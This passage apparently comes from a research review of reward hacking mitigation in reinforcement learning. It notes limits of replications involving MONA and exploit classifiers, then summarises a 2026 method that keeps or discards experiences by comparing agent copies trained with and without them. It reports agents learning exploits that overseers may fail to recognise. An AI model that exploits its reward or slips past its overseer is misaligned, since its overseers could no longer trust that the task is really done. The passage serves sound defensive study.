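The first two rows come from results the original team released, so they don't independently replicate the neural-network runs. The learned-approval run lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The zero in the last row isn't good evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to exploit it. Heath's classifiers also needed labelled examples of the exploit, whereas MONA is meant for exploits that the overseer can't recognise.

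*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) keeps ordinary long-horizon training but uses a temporarily fixed evaluation to decide which experiences the agent may learn from. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without it. It scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. The method freezes these estimates only during the comparison, then continues training them on the experiences it accepts.

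In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, while the standard algorithms learned the exploits. On the robot tasks, a policy that stopped learning after an initial round of training did much worse, which suggests that continued learning mattered. The method needs initial data without exploits, which for the gridworlds meant building versions of the tasks where cheating was impossible. Its guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. If the estimates are within $\epsilon$ of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the true return by at most $2\epsilon$ compared with rejecting it, but many small losses could add up over a long run.
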